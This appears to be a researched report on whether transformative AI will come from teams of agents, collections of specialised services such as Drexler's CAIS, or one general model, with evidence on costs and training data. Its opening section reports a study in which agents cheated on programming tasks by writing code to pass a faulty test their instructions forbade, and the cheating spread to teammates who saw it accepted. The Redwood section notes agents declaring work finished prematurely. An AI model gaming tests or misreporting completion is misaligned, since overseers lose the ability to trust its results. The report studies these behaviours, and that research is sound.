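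Mistakes can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which their instructions forbade. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

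Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the submitted code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it was at least as good as the 99% checker in the calculation above. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated anyway. A chain of steps can therefore get worse as it goes on, even with an excellent checker at each step, if later agents can read the rejected work.

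Agents cheated less after a fresh start. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents reduced the share that cheated after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

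A developer can't estimate from these experiments how often such a chain reaction would start by itself, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### When a team does better than one agent

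Splitting work among agents adds overhead even when every agent is honest, because they must tell each other what they have found. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The researchers gave every design the same tools and the same total computing power, so each agent in a team had less computing power than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, design and task set.

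The table compares each kind of team's average score with a single agent's, from the worst design to the best.

| Type of work | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

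Averaged over everything, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference. In financial analysis, one agent on a team could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of budget before studying any of them in depth. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the blocks into place. The team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although both took no time, and used up its budget on messages.

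Kim and colleagues concluded that teams do badly when each step depends on the one before. But the moves in the Towers of Hanoi depend on each other just as strictly, and splitting the task into steps worked there. MAKER had two advantages over the Minecraft teams. Everything the next call needed fitted into a few lines, and the researchers could pay for at least three calls per move. Comparing designs on a fixed budget is fair, but it doesn't show what a developer could achieve by spending more.

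Teams also gained little when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved considerably since this study, so teams may now add less on tasks of this size. They might still help on much larger projects, which no single agent could complete.

### Software projects with cheap tests

Composition has gone furthest in practice in large programming projects. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, AI agents had a time horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. As of March 2026, he put the time horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years of human work, but thought it was much shorter for 90% reliability.

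The method depends on tests. The agent first writes tests for the program it has to build, then changes the program, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. A bad decision does little harm if a later test exposes it, so the assumption behind pⁿ, that one error ruins the task, no longer holds. If an agent can reliably notice and repair its mistakes, it can keep making progress however long the project is. When the tests are quick and easy to run, the developer can also use them as rewards in training.

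The author tried this on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low. The agents also tended to declare the work finished too early, and he had to remind them to continue.

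He ran the same system on a problem in AI research that also took little effort to check, but where others had already made the easy improvements. It made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and at deciding which to pursue, so it mostly made small adjustments.

### Work that depends on the whole

Some work is hard to split into steps because nobody can judge one part without understanding the rest. Each sentence of an essay can follow sensibly from the last while the argument as a whole establishes nothing, and a checker that reads one sentence at a time will miss the problem. An outline helps only if its writer understood the subject well enough to foresee what writing the essay would reveal. Redwood Research sees the same difficulty in software. Programs made of many separate features suit step-by-step improvement, but programs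 that run on many machines at once or depend on intricate algorithms are much harder to build that way.

One reader of the Redwood estimate replied that the agents' success so far mostly reflects how easy these tasks are to delegate. He suggested imagining an unlimited supply of people who each work on the project for a fixed time and then leave, and asking how long each would need to stay for the project to succeed. Someone reproducing an existing program can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece and leave. By this measure, a project that would take one person a year might have a horizon of only a few days or a week. He expected such a crowd to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and to write code that was hard to maintain, and the agents' output had much the same flaws.

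The author thought this was reasonably likely and said his own system mostly worked by splitting up tasks. He added that a one-week horizon would mean more under this definition than under METR's, because an AI that could match a relay of people each working for a week could speed up AI research a lot. He was unsure how much research could be done this way.

If the reader is right, these results are weak evidence that models have learned to manage a year-long project as one person would, but stronger evidence that a developer may not need to train such a model for every year-long project. A system whose parts each work for a few days can finish some such projects if the state of the work can be recorded in files and notes, and if tests that are easy to run cover most of what matters.

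Research contains both kinds of work. The table follows Redwood Research's judgements about AI research.

| Part of AI research | Suits short, checked steps? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code for an experiment with a precise specification | Yes | The agent can compare its results with a slower version known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tests are easy to write and run |
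| Trying out prompts and ways of organising agents | Yes, with a good benchmark | Each trial is cheap |
| Creating training environments | Unclear | Flaws are hard to spot, and nobody knows how much they matter |
| Making a full-scale training run more efficient | Mostly no | Checking a change takes expensive experiments |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | No | Both depend on judgement |

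Tasks in other sciences probably divide in a similar way. A system can search ten thousand papers for a measurement, or run a specified analysis on a hundred datasets, with little loss from splitting the work. But deciding that an odd reading in one of those datasets is worth a new experiment takes someone who knows what the other ninety-nine showed and what the theory predicts. A laboratory can split up the experiment too, but if each trial takes months, the agents can't correct their mistakes by trying again.

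A Redwood Research author expected excellent performance on the easily checked parts of the work to speed up AI companies moderately, until the other parts held them back. The author also thought that much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so very fast agents with ordinary judgement could do months of work on a project while people supplied the ideas.

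## Many specialised systems or one general model

MAKER made its million moves by calling one small language model repeatedly. A developer could instead use a specialised model for each kind of step, which is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind when he guessed that a combination of AIs would automate science. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already worked out a detailed version of this idea. His critics replied that one general system would eventually do better, and later developments have partly tested both views.

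### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become able to do everything people do without anyone building a single all-purpose agent. He started from how developers already worked, which was to pick a task, such as translating text, and train a system to do it well. He called such a system a service. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, defined a service as an AI system built for a particular task, with bounds on its output, resource use and running time.

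A system that is "narrow" in Drexler's sense has a bounded job, but its knowledge can be as broad as the job requires. A translation service might outperform every human translator, and it might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to do so. It would still only take in text and return text.

Drexler then treated AI research as one more set of services. If AI gradually automates the tasks people do, it will also automate the tasks that make up AI research. By 2017, researchers had used automated search to choose training settings, design parts of networks and find better variants of gradient descent. People still had to define what each search could consider, and Drexler expected them to continue to do so for some time. Even so, faster testing would help researchers get more out of their own ideas, and the resulting AI would give them better research tools. Progress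 could therefore speed up enormously without any system that rewrites itself.

The most important service in his scheme is the one that builds new services. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which wards will run out of beds, and no existing service can do it. The staff use one service to work out what they need. Others propose a design, train the new system and try to make it fail. After the launch, another collects its errors for the next version. The hospital gets a new narrow system, though none of the services that built it could have predicted a bed shortage.

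Drexler equated general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, the whole collection of AI services is general even if each service is specialised. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

The collection also needs a way to find the right service for a job. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, with similar ones close together. A new task would go to the nearest services, or to the service builders if nothing suitable was near.

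Cotra's long-horizon model has to learn new skills by itself, about as efficiently as a person. In Drexler's scheme, the systems that do the work may never learn anything after their release. The development services do the learning, and they can use far more data than any one worker encounters, such as data from the millions of miles that a company's cars drive in a day. They can therefore learn common tasks even if they learn inefficiently. But if it takes a million examples to build a new service, the collection can't take on a task that has come up only five times.

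The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, illustrated this problem with planning a defence against nuclear attack. There are few past cases to train on, and people would rely on common sense, which they presumably have because they understand thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agreed that some tasks would require broad models of the world, reasoning across many fields and an ability to learn on the fly, perhaps using designs that didn't exist yet. Drexler still classed a system with these abilities as a service.

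That answer defends CAIS but weakens its claims. If a service can be a broad reasoner that learns quickly, CAIS no longer implies that the parts will be narrow, and one service might do the work of many others. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) worried that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy idea of AGI with a fuzzy idea of a service.

### Would separate services keep relearning the same things?

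Ngo's main argument against specialisation was that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, combining those services in one system is probably more efficient, especially if the system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining.

A simple cost comparison shows what this depends on. Suppose a developer wants n services. Each needs some general knowledge that costs S to train and a particular skill that costs s. Training them separately costs

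n × (S + s),

while training the general knowledge once and adding the skills afterwards costs

S + n × s.

With 100 services, S = 99 and s = 1, separate training takes 10,000 units and shared training takes 199. But if the tasks have little in common, so that S = 1 and s = 99, the totals are 10,000 and 9,901, and sharing saves only about 1%.

Drexler thought much of the world's work was like the second case. In an email exchange with Shah, he gave examples such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek, celestial mechanics and traffic planning, and said that direct links between such skills were likely to be sparse. He attributed this to the nature of the tasks rather than the limits of human minds, but Shah suspected that human limits were the reason. Shah pointed out that academics who move between fields sometimes make large contributions that more experienced researchers there could not, which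 suggests that ways of solving problems carry over.

Shah's other evidence was the success of end-to-end training. In an older vision system, one program might find edges, another might group them into shapes, and people decided what the programs passed to each other. In end-to-end training, a single network learns every step from image to answer, including what its early stages pass on. Computer vision and language processing had improved greatly after this change, and robotics seemed to be following. Shah concluded that, given enough data and computation, an integrated system would beat a collection of services at any particular task. He accepted that a structured system would cope better with situations unlike its training.

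Drexler replied that the success of end-to-end training on single tasks didn't show that it could work for a broad set of tasks. Translation has one input and one output, whereas a broad set of tasks has many, linked in a wide network. He thought developers would do better by training well-focused skills and combining them. Translation and speech recognition services can also both use what a single language component has learned, without being merged.

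One reader of Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which services stay separate in name but are trained together. If a language service supplies a translator, a spelling corrector and a text classifier, the developer can use the errors from all three to improve the language service for each of them. Shah broadly agreed, but noted that as training integrated the services, people would find it harder to understand what passed between them. The choice between modules and a single system is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can change the degree of integration as computation gets cheaper.

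OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In a 2023 review of his predictions, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services.

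He kept the rest of his earlier view. He said developers and users still adapted general models to particular jobs with extra training or instructions, and that the adapted versions were often better, cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. He now held that "generality facilitates specialization". He also expected leading language products to use several models, even for tasks involving only language.

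The restatement changes what CAIS implies about the path to transformative AI. In the 2019 version, general ability was supposed to come from the collection of specialised systems. In the 2023 version, much of it comes from a model that was broad before anyone gave it a role, and the roles make that model more useful. In the cost comparison, S turned out to be large for anything that involves language.

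### Who does the combining?

Even with excellent services for every subject, someone has to decide which of them a new project needs and what each should do. Ngo argued that this is hard and requires a broad understanding of the world. A system that assigned the work might also need very long training episodes, because it would have to carry out a complicated plan and deal with whatever went wrong. If so, it would need much the same training as Cotra's single model.

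Drexler's method of matching tasks to nearby services answers only part of this. It could find a service that predicts how a molecule folds, but a drug project also needs someone to notice that the folding question matters, and to drop it when a toxicity result makes the molecule useless. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also build the overseer from bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. That leaves open whether a collection of planners and checkers can oversee a project as well as one system that understands all of it.

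Some work may be impossible to divide between systems. Ngo gave the example of writing his own critique of Drexler, when he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind almost the whole time, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He didn't deny that a good system might have modules, but he objected to modules whose jobs people had specified or could understand, since a training process free to choose its own divisions would probably find better ones.

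Language models have made integration easier than either side expected, because any two of them can exchange ordinary text. A coordinating model can describe a job in a paragraph and read the answer, but only because it already understands a wide range of subjects. The ease of combining systems in 2026 is therefore partly a product of general models, and is weak evidence that narrow systems could have organised themselves.

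### What competition might favour

Drexler's critics mostly agreed with him that collections of AI services would come before a single general system. Ngo thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do nearly everything, and Shah expected services first because structured methods need less computation. They disagreed with Drexler about what would happen later. Shah thought integrated systems would gradually replace the collections, and Ngo thought unified agents would overtake them.

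Ngo thought companies would remove people from the process and then merge the services, because doing so would be more efficient. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, a company has little reason to keep paying a chief executive. The company then has an overall system that both decides and acts. Alexander argued that if a system that only produced plans for people was less effective than an agent, someone would eventually want to build the agent. He knew that Drexler disagreed but wrote that he didn't understand why.

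In the report, Drexler answered that customers pay for results, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and no single result requires every skill. He accepted that AI would take over decisions that had to be made quickly. For strategy, he thought quality mattered more than speed, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer a person excellent options. He also expected senior people to want to keep their authority. He still thought someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to build them.

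This exchange mixes two issues that Shah later separated. One is whether a system consists of distinct modules or a single well-integrated whole. The other is whether it pursues long-term goals of its own. A system can be integrated without having such goals, as when a general language model translates a letter and stops. Drexler wrote mainly to challenge the assumption that very capable AI must be a goal-seeking agent, and he could be right about that even if one model performs every task. The number of models and the breadth of each matter more to the question of how developers might reach transformative AI.

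### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) revived the idea that general ability could be spread over many systems. They proposed that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of language-model agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. The agents would have different skills and tools, and would pass each job to whichever of them could do it best.

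Their example is a report on a company's finances that none of the agents could produce alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for news and official filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the documents, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the coordinator writes up the results.

The economic argument is that a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. That demand supports many specialised agents and the routing software that connects them. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents find and use one another's skills. General ability could build up slowly as agents joined the network, or arrive suddenly when someone introduced a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for human specialists in the network, as long as the agents set the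 objectives and people do only narrow jobs for them.

The financial report is a less convincing example than it appears, because its agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer can give one agent a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the teams that outperformed single agents at financial analysis had the same tools as those agents. They did better because they worked in parallel on a limited budget, so their advantage isn't evidence that they had complementary abilities.

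The hypothesis also relied on the weaknesses of individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. The latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so a patchwork is now the only option for fewer jobs of moderate length.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a useful test for whether a patchwork has emerged. A network of agents must routinely solve problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough different kinds of thinking to count as general. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to give the best single member the same tools as the network, and probably the same total computation. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that the members may be copies of a single base model, which would make coordination easier. A network could then pass the test even if one training run had produced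 all of its abilities.

### Is human intelligence general?

A more radical defence of specialisation rejects the assumption that people are general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution made people good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we fail to notice the tasks outside that set. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who loses easily to a good chess program on an ordinary computer. The paper concludes that people are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good only in comparison with other people.

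Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They claimed that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

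This may be true, but it matters little for transformative AI, which must do the kinds of science that people do. A system that matched the abilities of the whole human species would be more than enough, even if those abilities count as specialised.

Their argument about machine learning is more relevant. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem, and point out that a network trained on several tasks can get worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. They conclude that a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that has to cover many, so tasks as different as protein folding and laundry folding should have separate systems.

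The theorem proves less than this suggests, because it compares methods over all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern. The problems people care about share a good deal of structure. Experiments are needed to find out whether programming practice helps a model with biology. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, so they and Shah disagree mainly about how much structure tasks share.

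They also mention models that send each query to only some of their parameters. Such a model specialises internally, but a developer still trains it as one system, so it doesn't support the idea that separate narrow products will combine. They propose judging AI by how fast it can learn new skills. This is close to the ability Cotra thought her single model would need, so a single fast learner could satisfy them if it specialised separately for each job.

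Human science works partly like that. A chemist and a historian start with much the same brain and learning ability, and years of different experience make them specialists. A university's division of labour is good evidence that specialists are useful, but not that they must be designed differently.

### Contests between specialised and general systems

OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI took o1, a general reasoning model, trained it further on programming and added a strategy designed for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked them and submitted up to 50 per problem. It scored 213 points, near the middle of the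 human contestants. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

A later general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems with the normal 50 submissions and no hand-built strategy. On Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings, o1 reached a rating of 1,673, o1-ioi with its full strategy reached 2,214, and o3 reached 2,724. o3 had also learned by itself to check its solutions to hard problems by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its answers with those of the faster one.

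OpenAI's researchers improved performance a great deal by adding specialisation, but one more generation of general training helped about twice as much. This is evidence against hand-built strategies. It is a weaker test of narrow models, because o1-ioi was itself an adapted general model and o3 had more training. The researchers might also have improved o3 further if they had built a strategy around it.

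Google DeepMind tested two relatively specialised systems on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

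In 2025, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35 and reached the gold standard. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit, though Google had given it extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to consult. An experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI also scored 35. The problems were different from those of 2024, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Specialised systems had improved too. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs a computer can check, also solved five of the six problems that year.

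General models had caught up with the best specialists at olympiad mathematics within a year, though they hadn't clearly outscored them, and the problems needed far less preparation. The same kind of model could also write software or summarise a contract. A developer who can get one such system has less reason to pay for a separate one for each subject, unless the separate ones are much cheaper or more reliable. Proofs that a computer can check are a real advantage in mathematics, but a general model can learn to write those too.

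The case for specialised models is stronger in biology. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained to predict protein structures. Its predictions were far more accurate than those of earlier methods. Much of the information such a system needs is in measured structures and sequences, and people have put only a small part of it into words.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2, a general model, designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on its designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates for testing, so the overall success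 rate doesn't show how much each kind of model contributed. A researcher could find out by having the general model and the specialised ones attempt the same targets separately, and then together.

### Three kinds of integration

"Integrating narrow systems" can describe very different arrangements. A company might join separately trained narrow models, as in older voice assistants, which used one model to recognise speech and another to produce it. It might have one general model use specialised tools, as in the protein work. Or it might run many copies of one general model in different roles, with one copy planning a program while others write and test it.

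| Arrangement | Source of the system's breadth | Support for Karnofsky's integration account |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained narrow models | The combination | Strong |
| One general model with specialised tools | Mostly the general model | Partial, if trained narrow systems do essential work |
| Copies of one general model in different roles | The general model | Weak |

Current agents mostly use the second and third arrangements in the table, often together. MAKER and Vaid's networks of 256 agents both used copies of one model. Coding agents also rely on tools, but many of these are ordinary untrained software, such as compilers and search programs, and using them doesn't count here as integrating narrow AI systems. A protein model is a better example of a narrow system, because it has learned something about biology that the general model may not know.

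Some products are harder to classify. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The system combined several models, but both the fast model and the reasoning model were general. Companies also fine-tune one base model into separate assistants for law, medicine and programming. These assistants may end up with quite different skills, but they all got their command of language and most of their background knowledge from the same pretraining.

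A developer can test where a system's breadth comes from by removing or replacing its parts. If the developer removes the protein models from a general research agent, it may get much worse at designing proteins, but it can still read papers and analyse data. If the developer replaces its general model with a narrow one, the agent probably can't do any of these jobs. In an integrated system like the one Karnofsky described, no single replacement would do so much damage, because the breadth would be spread over many parts.

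Karnofsky's phrase "some combination" is loose enough to include a team of copies of one model. But a broad language model never went through the narrow stage he expected, although its gradual improvement over many releases does fit his account.

Drexler's idea of a service that builds other services may be the part of his scheme that holds up best, with a general model providing that service. KLong reproduces machine-learning papers, which can already include training small models for particular tasks. An agent that can do this reliably could train a narrow model on a laboratory's own measurements whenever a project needed one, then use it as a tool. A research system might then contain thousands of specialised models produced by the general model, whereas Karnofsky expected the specialised ones to come first.

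## How use in the economy supplies data and money for broader systems

Karnofsky expected useful narrow systems to become broader because they would bring in money, data on how people work with AI, and knowledge of what kept AI from doing more of a job. He thought the process might even reinforce itself, with profitable applications attracting investment, investment speeding up the improvement of algorithms and chips, and those improvements making more applications profitable. In 2021 he described this as a possibility, among the "coulds" and "mights".

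Outsiders can partly check his account. If sales pay for broader systems, revenue should cover much of the cost of building them, or at least persuade investors to cover it. If use supplies the data, developers should be training new models on records of customers' work. If use reveals the obstacles, developers should be turning failures in real work into training exercises. The next model should also handle new kinds of work, since a company could instead spend the same money and data on making its old product cheaper.

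### Revenue and investment

AI companies usually report their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. These two figures add up to about five times the combined run rate at the start of the year.

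Run rates make a fast-growing company look larger than its accounts do. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its full-year revenue was $4.6 billion and its operating loss was nearly twice that (Peck, 2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, citing Reuters' account of the company's prospectus).

Some of the growth comes from better models and some from more firms adopting existing ones. You and Bye connect the jump in 2026 with coding agents, which passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar jump when it launched ChatGPT. Its earlier model, GPT-3, had been a niche product earning at most tens of millions of dollars a year. In both cases a more capable system brought in the money. For the loop to continue, that money has to lead to more capable systems, and You and Bye think it does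 so by paying for computation.

So far, investors have paid for much of that computation before the sales arrived. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and were heading for $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported that such spending would use up nearly all the cash from the largest cloud companies' operations in 2026. Peck cites two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, who calculated that since 2024 six large technology companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more than their AI revenue. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects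 data-centre spending to stay far above revenue through 2030.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 11 times the company's annual revenue run rate. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, which is more than it now earns.

Strong sales therefore help fund broader systems mostly by leading investors to expect that those systems will sell even better, and to pay for them in advance. This is faster than relying on profits, but investors can stop. Bernstein and Cummings point out that many of the chips lose their value after about five years, and they think investors are likely to lose patience. Cummings still expects trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but not soon enough to justify the present investments.

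If investors did retreat, development would probably slow down rather than stop. Developers would have to rely on revenue from customers, which is now substantial. In an article for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue is now more than three times that, although much of it has to pay for running models for customers.

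### Data from customers

Programming is the clearest example of how use can supply data. Cursor's users provide it at almost no cost whenever they accept or reject a suggested edit. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that user data let Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* recommends that other companies set up the same feedback loop between product and model, so that their expertise accumulates in the model's parameters.

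This is good evidence that use improves a product at its own job, but weaker evidence that use makes a system broader, because Cursor optimised its Composer model specifically for its own editor. Customers' data could broaden the model only if customers gave it tasks it couldn't yet do and let Cursor see how those tasks should have been done.

Having users doesn't guarantee having their data, either. Google owns Docs, Sheets, Drive and Maps, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel still described training Gemini on that behaviour as something for the future, and expected internal politics to delay it more than technology would. Companies also restrict other developers' access to their products. Google has tightened its limits on automated access to Gmail. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its website and has sued Perplexity,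 an AI search company, over a shopping agent.

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, an AI policy writer, concludes that developers will have to persuade customers to share what they know. He suggests that organisations with detailed records of some real economic activity have far more bargaining power than they realise, and that Europe's industrial firms may be among them.

### Data that developers buy or make

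Developers seem to get most of their reinforcement learning material from sources other than their customers. A training environment is software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a shopping website. Each task gives the model a goal in that environment, and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and environment companies about the market for these environments. They described copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. They also gave prices, though the price for a copy of an ordinary website comes from SemiAnalysis.

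| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A developer's contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Mathematics and programming tasks came first, and office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records are now growing quickly. One founder said that developers look for work that is valuable and easy to measure.

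Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, and OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. Five hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, which is very little for such a company. Tasks cost more in total because a developer needs so many. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. The interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says one supplier went from a run rate of $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months.

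These sums are still small next to the cost of computation, and some suppliers think they should be larger. Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that makes programming tasks for AI developers. In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, they estimated how much computation a developer would soon spend on each task. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at xAI's price of $15 per million tokens for Grok 4:

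500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. They argued that spending that much computation on a $100 task would be wasteful, because the model learns little from a poor task. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Most prices in the table are lower. They also valued computation at what customers would pay for it, which is more than the chips cost to run, and they profit if developers buy expensive tasks. But their main point holds at lower prices too, because a developer that spends heavily on attempts has good reason to check that the tasks are worth attempting.

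Developers can also make tasks from records of ordinary work. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keeps a history of changes and the tests that came with them. If a test fails before a change and passes afterwards, a program can turn the change into a task and use the test as the grader. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed changes, or about one for every 21 changes. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. Demand is high, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups for their private code.

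Few other occupations keep records this complete. *How to fully automate software engineering*, by the founders of Mechanize (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), predicts that developers will begin with data from professionals at work, so that a model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. Reed imagines an extreme version in which Anthropic builds factories and hires workers who wear cameras and motion sensors all day. That would be slow and very expensive, but it wouldn't require customers.

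Only some of these data depend on people using AI:

| Source of data | Example | Must customers be using AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of a product in use | Edits that Cursor's users accept | Yes |
| Traces of ordinary work | Code changes and tests on GitHub | No |
| Recordings of paid workers | Factory staff wearing cameras | No |
| Tasks that experts write | Preparing a tax return for an invented person | No |
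| Copies of software | An imitation of Slack | No |

Karnofsky's link from use to data is therefore weaker than his link from use to money. Developers use money from customers and investors to buy most of the practice that he expected use to supply. Use still has some influence on what they buy, because they learn from sales which kinds of work are valuable.

### Turning failures into exercises

According to Mechanize, one engineer usually builds a task from first idea to delivery, which takes about a week. A task could start from almost anything that coding agents do badly, but the company has found it more efficient to identify a specific weakness and build the task around it.

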